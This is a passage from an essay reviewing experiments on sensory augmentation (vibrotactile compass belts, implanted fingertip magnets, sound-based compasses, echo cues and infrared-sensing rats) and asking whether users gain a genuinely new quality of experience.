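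R.B. walked back more accurately with the belt but said that nothing about his experience of space had changed. Most of the sighted wearers said that their experience had changed, but as a group they did not walk back more accurately. Among the belt wearers, then, reported changes in experience did not go along with better performance. Similarly, Ortiz's blind volunteers who reported lights were no better at judging lines than those who did not.

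### More wearers, fewer questions about experience

Later belt studies included more people but concentrated on how useful the belt is. Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*, gave belts to 11 blind people, five of them blind from birth, for seven weeks. After a week, wearers felt more confident when crossing roads and open spaces, and safer in unfamiliar places. The study had no control group, and one of the researchers works for feelSpace, the company that sells the belt. In behavioural tests, only four people who had lost their sight later in life provided data for the analysis, and they did not improve significantly after four to five weeks with the belt.

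The researchers asked wearers every week how they perceived the belt, but the article deals with confidence, safety and orientation, and reports nothing about a new quality of experience. Wearers rated the belt's help with orientation highly after one week, and these ratings did not change significantly afterward. One wearer said in the first week that "one directly transfers the signal into direction". Since this took a week at most, the wearer had probably learned what the buzz means, and the remark does not suggest that the buzz had begun to feel different.

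In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, Schmidt and colleagues tested the belt in virtual reality. Twenty-seven wearers first trained with the belt for six weeks of everyday life, while 26 controls had no training. Everyone then explored a virtual city of 236 buildings for two and a half hours, and the wearers' belts signalled the city's north. Afterwards, the wearers pointed to buildings with a median error of 28 degrees, compared with 37 for the controls, and took a median of 120 seconds to find their way to a building, compared with 163.

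The most interesting test for the three readings was done with the belts off. The wearers stood in front of various buildings and pointed north with a median error of 32 degrees. The controls' error was 111 degrees, but nobody had told them where north was, so they could only guess. The wearers had evidently built the direction of north into their memory of the city. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* is good evidence that the belt can enrich people's knowledge of a place, though the statistical tests overstate its certainty by treating thousands of answers from 53 people as if each came from a different person. The wearers also filled in weekly questionnaires about the belt, but the researchers analysed only how long they had worn it and trained with it.

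### What the wearers wrote

The remarks closest to describing a new quality are in the diaries and interviews of the seven-week study. In the sixth week one wearer called direction "one information more that is always available", and added that it did not depend on sight or on mental maps. The wearer may have been trying to describe a feel of north, but they were writing about information, and the belt does supply information that eyes and memory do not. Another wearer had already written in the first week that each place now had "an additional information", though they could not yet connect it all. If a new quality comes only with mastery, as the sensorimotor theory suggests, the first week seems too early for one to have appeared.

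Other remarks are about space. A third wearer wrote that "space is getting wider and deeper", because landmarks that were out of sight now extended it beyond what they could see. A fourth felt the signal as pointing north or to particular places, such as the university or a desk at home. These descriptions fit rather well with Martin and Le Corre's spatial view, on which people can experience places without any colour, sound or feel in them. They also resemble the ordinary experience of sitting in a windowless room and being aware that the street is behind you.

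One control said that with a lot of concentration they could include the points of the compass in their perception of space, but that "without deliberately doing this nothing changes". If this effort produced something much like what the wearers described, then the belt only made the awareness of direction constant and easy, which is a real change in experience but does not add a new kind of quality to it.

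Wearers also reported that the buzz faded. In the sixth week one said they used the signal without being aware of it ("I just use it"). According to *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, a review that covers the belt, people stopped noticing the vibration over time but could still incorporate it into their sense of direction. This is a little too simple, because wearers seem to have been able to feel the buzz when they attended to it, as people can with the feel of a shirt. The wearer who had felt the signal as a pointer said in the fifth week that they still felt it consciously when they needed it, such as to get their bearings, and R.B. could find the vibration again by concentrating.

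The wearers' richer experience of space and the fading of the buzz would explain nearly everything they are known to have said. The exception is the bare "yes" that eight people gave to a question about a new sense of space, which did not ask whether north had a feel of its own. A defender of a new quality can reply that such a feel would be hard to put into words, as Nagel's group had warned. That could explain why descriptions are missing, but it gives no reason to think there was anything to describe.

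A compass that signals north by sound, such as the NaviEar, could show whether any new feel the belt gives is a feel of north or only of vibration around the waist. *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?* (Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, 2022) tested NaviEar users for automaticity.

Seven weeks may also be too short for a new quality of experience to develop. The wearers' ratings were still rising when the study ended, and König's group expect longer training to have stronger effects. People with a compass fixed to their bodies could train for much longer. The North Sense, for example, attaches to the chest with titanium piercings, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Artificial Sixth Sense Helps Humans Orient Themselves in the World*. Years of wear would allow more time for a new quality to develop, but also for the wearer to stop noticing the signal on the skin. Someone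 who reported a sense of north after all that time would still have to say whether it was more than effortlessly knowing which way north is.

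## Whether implanted magnets add anything beyond touch

A magnet under the skin of a fingertip stays there day and night, so its wearer can have far longer to get used to its signals than the seven weeks of the belt studies. One engineer kept a magnet for almost ten years and, like many wearers, called it a sixth sense. Wearers can clearly notice things that other people can't, such as the field around a transformer, but it is less clear what this is like for them. They might feel something unlike touch, an ordinary buzz caused by a magnetic field, or a shape in the space around the transformer.

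### From a magnetic field to a touch

When a magnetic field moves an implanted magnet, ordinary touch receptors respond, so the body gains no receptor for magnetism. Fougues and Kheddar, in *Haptic Implants*, name the two main kinds as Meissner corpuscles, which respond best to vibrations of around 50 Hz, and Pacinian corpuscles, which respond best at 200 to 300 Hz. They found that an implant worked best in fields alternating at 50 to 300 Hz. It could pick up alternating fields of about one microtesla, far weaker than the Earth's field, which is steady and so doesn't shake the magnet.

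Harrison (2014), in *Sensory Enhancement, A Pilot Perceptual Study of Subdermal Magnetic Implants*, points out that an implant does not widen the range of vibrations people can feel or make them more sensitive to pressure. The wearer can now respond to magnetic fields, but through an unchanged sense of touch.

This doesn't prove that the experience must feel like touch. A sensorimotor theorist would point out that a magnetic field behaves differently from an object's surface. It doesn't stop the hand, it passes through a plastic case, and how strong it feels depends on the angle of the finger. On that theory, a wearer who mastered these regularities might come to feel something other than touch.

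### Implants and glued-on magnets

Harrison, then a doctoral student at the University of Reading, compared seven people who had implanted magnets with seven who had magnets superglued to their skin in the same places. He matched the groups for sex and approximate age. Participants held the magnet still in or just above a wire coil, and a current in the coil made the magnet vibrate. A computer adjusted the signals according to each person's answers to find the limits of what they could feel.

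The table gives average results for smooth vibrations, without a few that Harrison excluded as outliers. The percentages show how much a signal had to change before people could reliably notice.

| What people had to notice | Implanted magnet | Glued-on magnet | Reliable difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vibration at 20 Hz | 38.9 milliamps | 68.2 milliamps | Yes |
| Any vibration at 200 Hz | 4.7 milliamps | 19.9 milliamps | Yes |
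| A change in strength at 20 Hz | 15% | 15% | No |
| A change in strength at 200 Hz | 20% | 16% | No |
| A change in frequency from 20 Hz | 22% | 23% | No |
| A change in frequency from 200 Hz | 19% | 26% | No |
| A change in length at 20 Hz | 22% | 25% | No |
| A change in length at 200 Hz | 25% | 37% | No |

People with implants could feel much weaker signals (p = 0.012 for the two frequencies together). Harrison attributes this to soft tissue letting a magnet move more freely than the surface of the skin does. Fougues and Kheddar describe the result as an advantage in telling signal strengths apart, but the groups did about equally well on that test. The groups also didn't differ overall in how quickly they reacted to a vibration or in how long a gap they needed between pulses to count them.

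Harrison found no sign that implanted magnets help people tell more signals apart, which one might expect them to do if they gave a richer range of sensations. But with seven people in each group, he could easily have missed a moderate difference. Five of the seven people with implants had also had them for only about three or four months, and Fougues and Kheddar say that the surrounding tissue takes three to six months to settle. A more basic limitation is that participants kept still while a coil produced the vibration, so the results show how well they could feel vibrations, not what it is like to move a hand through a field.

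In *Subdermal Magnetic Implants*, Harrison, Warwick and Ruiz (2018) describe the same kinds of test and again report that people with implants needed much smaller currents. The article seems to be a published version of the thesis, which Warwick and Ruiz supervised, so it probably shouldn't count as a second experiment.

Some participants described the vibrations in terms of sound without being asked. One person with an implant said "I'm sort of hearing it", and another spoke of turning the signal into sound. Harrison reports such descriptions from both groups, including people who had worn a glued-on magnet only for the tests, so the descriptions can't depend on having an implant or on years of practice. People also hear vibrations of 20 to 200 Hz as a low hum, so participants may simply have been reminded of one.

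### Vibration from inside the hand

An implant might still change the kind of touch that people feel. In *Novel Input and Output opportunities using an Implanted Magnet*, Strohmeier and McIntosh (2020) tested this on one person, Strohmeier himself, whose palm had contained a magnet since 2012. In an earlier experiment, ten people with a magnet on a fingernail had rated how strong different vibrations felt. They gave lower ratings to low and high frequencies than to those in between, as expected from the known sensitivity of skin. When Strohmeier did the same task with his implant, without knowing which vibration was coming, the low frequencies felt unexpectedly strong.

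He then rated ten frequencies between 16 and 448 Hz for strength, sharpness and deformation, meaning a feeling of pulling or pushing. Deformation was strongest below about 100 Hz. It felt slow and continuous, though the field was alternating dozens of times a second. Strohmeier and McIntosh suggest that sensing vibration from inside the body relies more on Meissner corpuscles than sensing vibration from outside does, but they call their data preliminary.

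Harrison's results don't support this explanation, though they don't rule it out. Both of his groups needed far more current at 20 Hz than at 200 Hz, and the effect of frequency did not differ reliably between them. But he measured the weakest vibration people could notice, while Strohmeier rated vibrations he could feel clearly. A magnet in soft tissue may also move further at low frequencies than one on a hard nail, which would make it feel stronger whichever receptors were responding.

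Even if Strohmeier and McIntosh are right, people ordinarily feel pulling and pushing by touch. Fougues and Kheddar varied the field around one wearer's implants and sorted the resulting sensations into seven kinds. They compared all but one to ordinary tactile experiences, such as stroking soft fur, running a finger along wire mesh and rolling a small ball against a surface. They offered no comparison for the other, a noisy, unpredictable feeling. An implant may combine familiar tactile qualities in unusual ways, but neither study describes a quality that is foreign to touch.

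### What wearers say

The fullest first-hand account is a blog that an electrical engineer kept from 2008 until its final post, *Implants removed. The end!* (2018). At first the engineer noticed only that adapters buzzed. After some months, the engineer could recognise particular devices, and compared the change to taking off latex gloves and touching a surface with bare skin. An alarm clock's field felt "smooth and clean", and a razor adapter's felt "gritty". The engineer once found a lost magnet under a couch by its pull alone.

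Other wearers describe fields in terms of touch. In *A Six Month Retrospective*, published by the body modification magazine BME, the writer compares the feeling to vibrating air combined with static electricity. In Popular Science's *Electrical Engineer Can Feel Magnetic Fields Through Magnets Implanted in His Fingertips*, a wearer says that alternating fields feel like the numbness after a knock to the elbow, and that permanent magnets feel like a tug. One of the 56 wearers in Harrison's survey called a battery charger's field "chunky" and an electric motor's field "fuzzy", like a warm wind across the skin.

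These descriptions mostly fit a familiar kind of feeling with an unfamiliar cause. The engineer did learn to feel a texture instead of a buzz, but people also learn to tell fabrics apart by feel without gaining a new sense. The engineer conceded that the ability was "technically" an extension of touch but still called it a sixth sense because it revealed things nobody could otherwise perceive. That is a reason to call the ability a new source of information, but it leaves open whether the feeling is new.

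An informal comparison on the blog supports this. The engineer glued a spare magnet to the left ring finger and compared it with the implant in the right one. The sensations were "remarkably similar", though weaker and more muffled. A friend who also glued one on could feel motors and transformers immediately, and said it felt like a small shock. So the basic feeling needs neither surgery nor practice, though recognising a device by its texture probably takes practice.

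Some wearers seem to feel the field itself and not just their finger. The BME writer was "completely unaware" of the magnets and said they could touch the field. This resembles a cane user's distal attribution, except that the field really does extend to the finger. Wearers can also explore the field by moving their hands. The engineer learned to find a field's strongest spot by shifting and turning a finger, and that spot was in a different place for a second implant at a different angle.

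Fougues and Kheddar produced something similar artificially, using a ring containing a small electromagnet and a sensor that tracked the hand. The implant vibrated more strongly as a finger moved deeper into a virtual object. They report that this was enough to recognise spheres and cubes without seeing them, but they give no scores. If so, an implant can convey a shape in apparently empty space. But people also recognise spheres and cubes by ordinary touch, so feeling a shape through an implant need not involve a new quality of experience. A magnetic field has a less familiar shape, and feeling it might be new in the same way as feeling an unfamiliar sculpture.

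The remark that best supports a new quality comes from the blog's third year. At a self-checkout, the engineer felt the machine deactivate an anti-theft tag, said it "wasn't just a sensation of vibration" and compared it to "hearing a silent sound". The engineer may have meant that the event itself was immediately obvious, as when someone hears a door slam and doesn't think about the noise. The same post says that using the magnet had become as natural as taste or smell and needed no thought. Belt wearers said much the same about using the signal for north, but ease of use can develop without any change in how a signal feels.

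### Neil Harbisson's antenna

Neil Harbisson, an artist born completely colour-blind, has a surgically attached device that turns colour into sound. A camera on an antenna detects the colour in front of him, and the device plays a matching tone that he hears through the bones of his skull. According to Harrison, Harbisson said in 2012 that he could recognise infrared and ultraviolet as well as the visible colours, and that he now dreamed in colour.

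An implanted magnet moves at the frequency of the field, so the grittiness felt near an adapter may reflect real irregularities in its current. Light alternates far too fast to hear, so Harbisson's device needs a code that assigns a tone to each colour. The comparison with reading therefore suits his device better than it suits the magnet.

Harbisson hears infrared as another tone within the range people can already hear. The tone may have come to mean infrared to him as directly as a word means its object, but that doesn't give it a quality outside hearing. His dreams don't settle the matter either. PF and GB could compare their experiences with colours they remembered, but Harbisson has never seen a hue, so he could reasonably count a dream full of meaningful tones as a dream in colour.

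### How far to trust the wearers

People who have magnets implanted in their fingers are not a random sample. In Harrison's survey, 60 percent of those who gave a reason had done it to sense magnetic fields. More than half had heard about implants through body-modification or human-enhancement groups, where people were already calling the result "magnetic vision" or a sixth sense. Harrison, Strohmeier and Fougues all had implants themselves during their research. Wearers' use of the phrase "sixth sense" is therefore weak evidence that the magnets add anything beyond touch, because many had probably picked it up before they felt anything.

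The survey also makes wearers look more contented than their answers justify. Harrison reports that about 80 percent had no bad experiences, recurrent pain or hindrance, but half of all respondents left that question blank, and he counted the blanks as a no. He recruited respondents through forums and body-modification artists, which may have left out people who had lost interest.

Wearers are more reliable about what they can detect. One respondent, a computer technician, held a hand over a laptop and felt that its hard drive was spinning, contrary to what the customer had said. Someone could easily check claims like this by hiding devices in closed boxes, some of them switched off.

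Wearers also report problems with their implants. BME's *“Healthy” Magnetic Implant Removed* (2007) calls the effects of implants "absolutely wonderful" but shows the remains of a magnet that had disintegrated in a finger without any outward sign. The engineer had both implants removed in 2018 because they had weakened, were prone to injury and could have prevented an MRI scan. The coating of one turned out to be breaking apart. The engineer expected to miss the sixth sense and hoped to regain it by wearing a magnet in a ring, glove or false nail.

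This frankness makes the wearers' detailed descriptions more credible than their slogans. They wanted a new sense and had undergone surgery to get it, usually without an anaesthetic. If magnetic fields had felt unlike anything they had felt before, they had good reason to say so at length. But they mostly described the feeling in terms of grit, wind, tugging and buzzing. The BME writer first called the result "another sense", then corrected this to a "pseudo-sense" that extended touch in new directions.

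## Whether reports and tests can show that a quality is new

People with implanted magnets mostly described magnetic fields in terms of touch. But someone who had acquired a quality of experience that no human had felt before would also have to describe it in words learned for familiar sensations.

Daniel Kish, who has been blind since infancy, finds his way by clicking his tongue and listening for echoes. Negen, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Multisensory perception and decision-making with a new sensory skill*, quote him as saying that the echoes come as "flashes" and give him "a continuous sort of vision". He may have something like visual experience, or he may have chosen the words that best explain his ability to sighted people.

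Froese and Spiers (2007), in *Toward a Phenomenological Pragmatics of Enactive Perception*, ran into the same difficulty with their own device, a hand-held torch whose vibration varies with the distance to whatever it points at. After about an hour of practice, one of them found that corners and open doors had a distinctive pattern, which could be described as "touching objects out there". This could be the familiar quality of touch, felt in an unusual place, or a new quality described in familiar words.

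Froese and Spiers also point out that readers of this literature usually see an experimenter's summary instead of what users said. Defenders of the deference and dominance views cite the same summaries to support opposite conclusions. Froese and Spiers want researchers to learn to use the devices themselves and to train in describing their own experience. This would give better descriptions, but a researcher who has built a device to test a theory probably expects more from it than most participants do.

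Expectations are a problem for ordinary participants too. Many wearers of belts and magnets had hoped for a new sense, and the belt questionnaire asked its wearers every week whether they had one. The number of participants is also small. Witzel and colleagues list six earlier studies comparable to their own, with 12, 11, 9, 9, 4 and 1 participants, and the two groups of nine are the same people. Witzel was one of the ten participants in their own experiment.

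### Testing whether a compass signal becomes automatic

Witzel's group therefore looked for something they could measure without asking people what the signal felt like. They argue that perception is automatic, in that people see that a surface is red or hear that a sound came from the left without working it out. If a compass signal gave its users a feel of north, they should respond to it automatically too. A test of automaticity can rule out such a feel, but it cannot show that one exists.

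Their device, the NaviEar, has a sensor on the head and plays a bubbling sound through headphones that rest on the bones near the ears. The code copies a sailor's trick for judging the direction of the wind. Someone facing north hears the bubbles at full volume on both sides. As they turn towards the east, the right side fades to silence, and as they go on to face south, the left side fades too. Ten people practised with it in Paris for six to ten sessions of up to an hour, spread over about five days, mostly while walking around the city. They learned the code quickly and became faster at all the practice tasks. In a park, before and after this training, they took four tests:

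| What participants did | What automatic use should produce after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judged directions with the code shifted by a quarter turn | Slower and less accurate answers than with the usual code | They were slower at naming directions, but not clearly slower at pointing, and made no clear increase in errors |
| Walked a path and said whether the signal had behaved oddly | Reliable detection of distortions | 55 percent correct before training and 62 percent after, where guessing gives 50 |
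| Tried to walk nine metres in a straight line, blindfolded | More help from the signal than before training | The signal helped from the start, and training did not increase the help |
| Walked short paths with turns, blindfolded, while ignoring a false signal | Errors in the direction of the false signal | No reliable errors of this kind before or after |

Witzel and colleagues conclude that the training did not make the signal automatic enough to give participants a feel of north. If it had, they would have expected people to notice about 90 percent of the distortions. They suspect that participants used the NaviEar as an audible compass and worked out what the signal meant. With ten people, the tests could have missed a moderate effect, and months of practice might produce a feel of north even though five days did not.

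The participants' own answers were more encouraging. They rated how well the signal blended into their normal hearing at 1.7 out of 5 before training and 3.4 after, though they gave both ratings at the end, from memory. Half of them reported aftereffects. Some still seemed to hear the bubbles after taking the device off, and others had an immediate and accurate awareness of compass directions for some minutes. Someone who read only the questionnaire might think that a new sense was developing. The tests have also been given more weight than their results justify. Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation*, cite the NaviEar study among the evidence that a new signal can become "partly automatic".

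Even if a later group passed all four tests, that would not show that they had a new quality of experience. A well-learned code could produce the same results without making their experience feel any different, just as it could produce the interference found after training on The vOICe.

Automatic use may not even be necessary for a quality to be new. Someone who bites into an unfamiliar fruit has a new taste before learning what it signifies. The four tests measure whether people have absorbed what the bubbles mean, so failing them is evidence against a feel of north. But the bubbles could still have some unfamiliar quality that has nothing to do with direction.

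### Changing how far a turn feels

Schumann and O'Regan had found clearer signs of automatic use in a 2017 laboratory study. Their headphones make the sound of a waterfall seem to come from the north. Listeners do not have to learn a code, because they can already hear where a sound is coming from.

The experiment put this sound in conflict with the inner ear's sense of turning. Blindfolded people sat on a motorised chair in a dark room. During training the chair always turned 180 degrees, but for some people the waterfall moved as if they had turned 90 degrees, and for others as if they had turned 360. Before and after training, the chair turned them through various angles with the waterfall off and white noise in the headphones, and they set a pointer to show how far they thought they had turned.

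Among the 27 participants, those who had trained with the halved sound now judged turns to be smaller, and those who had trained with the doubled sound judged them to be larger. A second experiment, with 15 people and 25 minutes of training, varied the speed of the turns so that nobody could judge an angle by how long the turn lasted. Before training, people's estimates rose by about one degree for every extra degree the chair turned. At a second visit, typically five days later, they rose by only 0.67 degrees if people had trained with the halved sound and by 1.27 degrees if they had trained with the doubled sound.

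Nobody could have produced this result by decoding the signal, because there was none. Schumann and O'Regan seem right that the training changed perception and not just judgment. But the training changed how far people felt they had turned, and people can feel themselves turning without a compass. Schumann and O'Regan note that moving scenery recalibrates this feeling by a similar amount, and nobody thinks scenery gives people an extra sense.

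The signal sounded like a waterfall, and most participants heard it as staying in one place while they turned. The training probably worked so fast because the signal imitated a natural sound, but this also makes a new quality less likely, since listeners receive the signal as a sound. Witzel and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much of the automatic effect people learned and how much came from the way they already hear.

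### An echo that stands for distance

Negen's group used a signal that people do have to learn. Participants heard two clicks, and the gap between them stood for the distance of a hidden object, as it would if the second click were an echo. Sound travels at roughly 350 metres per second and has to go out and back, so an object *d* metres away gives a gap of

*t* = 2*d*/350 seconds,

or 57 thousandths of a second at 10 metres and 200 thousandths at 35. Wearing a virtual reality headset, participants sat on the deck of a ship and judged how far away a cartoon whale was hiding under the sea. After each guess, the whale surfaced and they saw how far off they had been.

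Twelve of the 14 participants had learned the cue by the end of the second hour-long session, and they went on to the remaining tests. In some trials, they also saw a cloud of small blocks begin to close in on the whale's position. People who combine two independent cues in the best possible way give more weight to the more reliable one, and their typical error becomes

*σ* = 1/√(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²),

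where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the errors with each cue alone. Two cues that each give an error of 20 percent should together give about 14. Participants were more precise with both cues than with the better one alone, but they did not reach this ideal. They gave the clicks a weight of 0.26 on average, when 0.39 would have been best.

They also chose between two distances faster with both cues than with sight alone. Their distance judgments did not get worse when they had to remember six digits at the same time. This is good evidence that they were not talking themselves through the task, though the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

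The last test was for forced fusion, in which people lose access to the separate cues and perceive only the combined result. Adults do this to some extent with different visual cues to depth. Eleven participants picked the odd one out of three presentations. In some trials, the clicks and the blocks of the odd one both indicated a greater distance than the others, or both a smaller one. In the rest, one cue indicated a greater distance and the other a smaller one, so their average hardly differed from that of the other presentations. Someone who perceived only the average would find these trials harder, but participants needed about the same size of difference to pick the odd one out in both kinds of trial.

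This absence of fusion is not evidence against a new quality, because sight and touch differ greatly in quality and they don't always fuse either. Someone who puts a straight stick into water can see a bend and feel that there isn't one. Nor is the successful combination evidence for a new quality. Negen and colleagues compare their cue to the beeps that help drivers to park. A driver can combine these with a look over the shoulder, quickly and without any inner speech, while still hearing them as ordinary beeps.

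Nardini's group, which includes some of the same researchers, has begun to interview people in detail about single moments of this kind of task. At first, people often describe the new cue and the familiar one as coming one after the other, but the two may merge after training. This would change how the experience unfolds, but both cues could keep the qualities they had.

### Judging what a signal resembles

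A more direct test would have people compare the signal with other sensations without naming any of them. Psychophysicists have long done this with colours. They show people a colour and ask which of two others is more like it, repeat this with many combinations, and have a computer place the colours on a map so that similar ones are close together. The colours form a ring, according to *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024). *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) reports that such maps can also reveal differences between people, including types of colour blindness. The method also works for touch. In *Tactile perception of randomly rough surfaces*, participants tapped or stroked three samples and said whether the left or the right one felt more like the one in the middle.

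To find out what a device's signals are like, users would have to compare them with ordinary sensations as well as with each other. In *Visual and Tactile Sensory Systems Share Common Features in Object Recognition*, one group rated how similar a set of objects looked, and another rated how similar they felt. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.82, even though the groups used different senses. A map of The vOICe's sounds that matched a map of seen shapes would therefore show that users had learned the shapes, which nobody doubts, but not what the sounds are like.

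Here is how that might work for a sighted person trained on a device like Bach-y-Rita's chair. The trainee rates how different two sensations are, from 0 for no difference to 10. The ordinary sensations are a plain buzz on the arm, a spot of light and a tone, and suppose that the trainee rates each of these as 8 away from the other two. On a map, they then form the corners of a triangle with equal sides. The question is where the device's signal belongs:

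| What the signal is like after training | Distance from buzz | Distance from light | Distance from tone | Does it fit on the flat map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still touch | 0 | 8 | 8 | Yes, at the buzz |
| Remapped to sight | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes, at the light |
| Half touch, half sight | 4 | 4 | 6.9 | Yes, midway between buzz and light |
| A new quality | 8 | 8 | 8 | No |

The only point on the flat map equally far from all three corners is the centre of the triangle, which is 4.6 from each and is where an even mixture of the three would go. A signal that is 8 from each corner has to sit above the map, like the tip of a pyramid, so the map needs another dimension. This gives a definite meaning to the difference between a new quality and a new combination of old ones, which is often unclear in verbal reports.

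Real ratings would be much messier. Some people would give every comparison between two senses the highest rating, and others might rate the signal as far from everything because they knew it was meant to be special. The trainee should therefore also rate the same signals before training. Another group could learn an ordinary code, such as Geldard's alphabet of buzzes, to show how far ratings move when a buzz merely acquires a meaning. If ratings of the device's signal moved no further than ratings of Geldard's letters, we would have no reason to credit the signal with a new quality.

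Nobody seems to have published a test like this with trained users of a substitution or augmentation device. Pesnot Lerousseau's participants rated how much The vOICe resembled hearing and seeing, but they compared it with the named senses, not with sensations they were having at the time. In *A direct comparison of sound and vibration as sources of stimulation* (de Paz and Travieso, 2023), 40 blindfolded people judged the strength of sounds and vibrations from a glove that signals how far the fingers are from an object, but not what the signals were like. Nardini's group recommends tests of performance, brain scans and interviews, but not judgments of similarity.

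### Whether there is always a fact to find

Even perfect ratings would leave a problem that the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates in *Quining Qualia* (1988). He imagines two professional tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer love the coffee they work with. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever but that he has become harder to please. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that the coffee now tastes different to him. Both rely on memory, and a change in either taste or standards could lead a taster to say that he used to like this coffee and now doesn't.

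Two belt wearers could disagree in the same way. One says the buzz feels as it always did, but he now knows from it at once where north is. The other says the buzz has become a feeling of north. Suppose they navigate equally well, pass the same tests of automaticity and give the same ratings of similarity. Most people would assume there is still a fact about whether their experiences differ, but Dennett thinks there may be no remaining respect in which they could differ.

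Dennett's reason is a general view about experience, which he set out in the 1991 book chapter *Qualia Disqualified*. To see red, on this view, is to be in a state that distinguishes red things from others and disposes a person to say and do certain things. Dennett imagines a robot that compares the red of Santa Claus's suit with the red of the American flag. It has stored the flag's red as 163, its camera gives 172 for the suit, and it subtracts one from the other. He holds that people's comparisons involve far richer associations but do not differ in kind from the robot's. According to Dennett, experience has no further, private quality, though it seems to have one.

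Dennett allows that evidence can favour one taster's account over the other's. If Chase could not recognise a coffee he had sipped a few minutes earlier, there would be little reason to believe his claim that the coffee tastes the same as it did years ago. Researchers can test belt wearers in a similar way by applying a plain buzz to the arm while the belt is running, so that the wearers can compare two present sensations instead of relying on memory.

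Someone who believes in qualities can reply that a fact may exist even when nobody can discover it. For example, there is a fact about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, though all trace of it has gone. Dennett would answer that everyone knows what sort of thing would have made it true that Caesar ate figs, but nobody can say what would make one wearer right and the other wrong once their abilities, reactions and comparisons all match. The believer will say that what it is like to be each wearer would make one right and the other wrong. Dennett denies this, and no experiment with a belt could settle the disagreement.

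The doubt is more troubling for some disputes about devices than for others. If a trainee reliably judged a signal to be very different from every familiar sensation, Dennett too could accept that the trainee had changed, since the change would show up in what the trainee can tell apart. Guarniero's report that the feeling of the pins faded is a harder case, because it is not clear that there is any fact about whether he stopped feeling the buzzing or only stopped noticing it.

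## What the experiments imply about processing unlike any human sense

Bats find moths by sonar, and some other animals may orient by the Earth's magnetic field. It is hard to learn what this is like for them because they can't describe it. Device users can, and some of them also respond to things that no human sense picks up. It is therefore tempting to treat them as a guide to what very different perceivers experience. The argument goes like this:

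1. A practised device user handles some information in a way that no human sense does.
2. The user's experience of that information has a certain character.
3. A perceiver whose senses are all unlike human ones would resemble the device user in this respect.
4. So that perceiver's experience would have the same sort of character.

The conclusion depends on what users actually experience, and there are three possibilities:

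| What users experience | Best evidence from users | What it would suggest about a very different perceiver |
|---|---|---|
| A new quality | Eight of nine belt wearers reported a new sense of space | It has qualities that no human has felt |
| A familiar quality | Magnet wearers describe grit and tugging, and some late-blind users of The vOICe see light | It has qualities much like human ones |
| No quality of its own | Some belt wearers used the signal without being aware of it | It uses the information without experiencing it |

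The evidence for a new quality is weak, because most of what belt wearers wrote describes a richer experience of ordinary space. Even if researchers established one of these possibilities for device users, extending the result to other perceivers would be risky.

### How human a device user remains

The compass belt changes only the input and how it varies as the wearer moves. The signal travels through the ordinary touch pathway, so if it still feels like a buzz after years of practice, that may be because the skin and touch cortex process it like any other vibration. A pigeon with a magnetic organ, if pigeons have one, need not feel a buzz, so the wearer's experience would be weak evidence about the pigeon's.

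A clearly new quality in belt wearers would be more informative, because it would show that changing the input can be enough to produce one, even with the same receptors and brain. A perceiver whose sense organs also differed would then be a good candidate for new qualities too.

Device signals also carry very little information. A belt with 16 motors gives one of only 16 readings at a time, whereas the optic nerve has about a million fibres. A quality as distinctive as colour may need a much richer signal, although smell carries very little information too, and smells are nothing like touches or sounds. A defender of new qualities would do better to appeal to variety, because people can tell many smells apart and smells resemble one another in many ways, while the belt's readings differ only in where the buzz is.

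Users who report a familiar quality may be drawing it from past experience. Eagleman and Perrotta quote Roger Behm, who used the BrainPort 33 years after he last saw and said of some balls on a table, "I mean I visually see them." They also mention a man who reported perceiving sound in his head after six months of wearing a wristband that turns sound into vibration. They say that nobody can verify this, and their article lists the wristband's maker as an affiliation.

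Behm had once seen, and the wristband user may once have heard, so both may have been remembering qualities of those senses. Peter Meijer, who invented The vOICe, wrote in a comment on the blog post *I can feel the light!* that he knew of nothing like light perception among users blind from birth. The post is by Eric Thomson, the neuroscientist who works with infrared-sensing rats. A perceiver that had never had human senses would have no human qualities to remember.

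The third possibility, that the signal has no quality of its own, is harder still to extend to other perceivers. Device users are already conscious, so an experiment can show at most that one channel lacks a quality, not that a whole perceiver lacks experience. According to Eagleman and Perrotta, people who wear the wristband report that after a few days the vibrations fade into the background but still help them identify nearby sounds. They are still aware that a dog is barking, and of much else. This shows that a signal can guide a conscious person unnoticed, which is very different from a system having no experience at all.

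### Rats that respond to infrared

Two groups have bypassed rats' sense organs by sending a signal straight into the cortex. This departs further from normal perception than a belt does, although rat cortex still processes the signal.

Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, first taught six rats to get water from whichever of three ports in a round chamber had its light on. They then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and put electrodes in the part of its touch cortex that serves the whiskers. An infrared lamp, whose light rats can't see, now marked the correct port. Stronger infrared produced faster electrical pulses, up to 400 a second, so the pulses sped up as a rat approached the lamp or turned towards it.

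At first the rats chose ports at random and occasionally scratched their faces when the pulses came. They took about 26 days to choose correctly more than 70 percent of the time. During training their scores rose from 41 to 93 percent, and they began sweeping their heads from side to side to find the lamp. When the experimenters left the lamp on but stopped the pulses in a check with two rats, correct choices fell from 69 to 8 percent, so the rats had not been seeing the lamp with their eyes.

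The scratching suggests that the pulses first felt like something on the face, and stimulating the same area in people does produce touch sensations. The later sweeping shows that the rats had learned to use the pulses to find something at a distance, but not that the pulses felt any different. Thomson and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the trained rats experienced a new sense or had learned to associate a touch with the lamp. In his blog post, Thomson adds that they used "perceive" to include unconscious perception. The rats may therefore have had a new quality of experience, a familiar one or none.

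The rats' training gives some support to the idea that they associated a touch with the lamp. Early on, the pulses came just before a visible light, so the rats could learn to treat them as a sign of something they already knew about. This resembles Deroy and Auvray's account of how people learn The vOICe. Recordings from two trained rats showed no group of cells devoted to infrared. Of 76 cells, 63 responded to a puff of air on the whiskers, and 52 of those also responded to the pulses. Only one cell responded to the pulses alone. If activity in these cells feels like touch, the infrared signal should feel like touch too.

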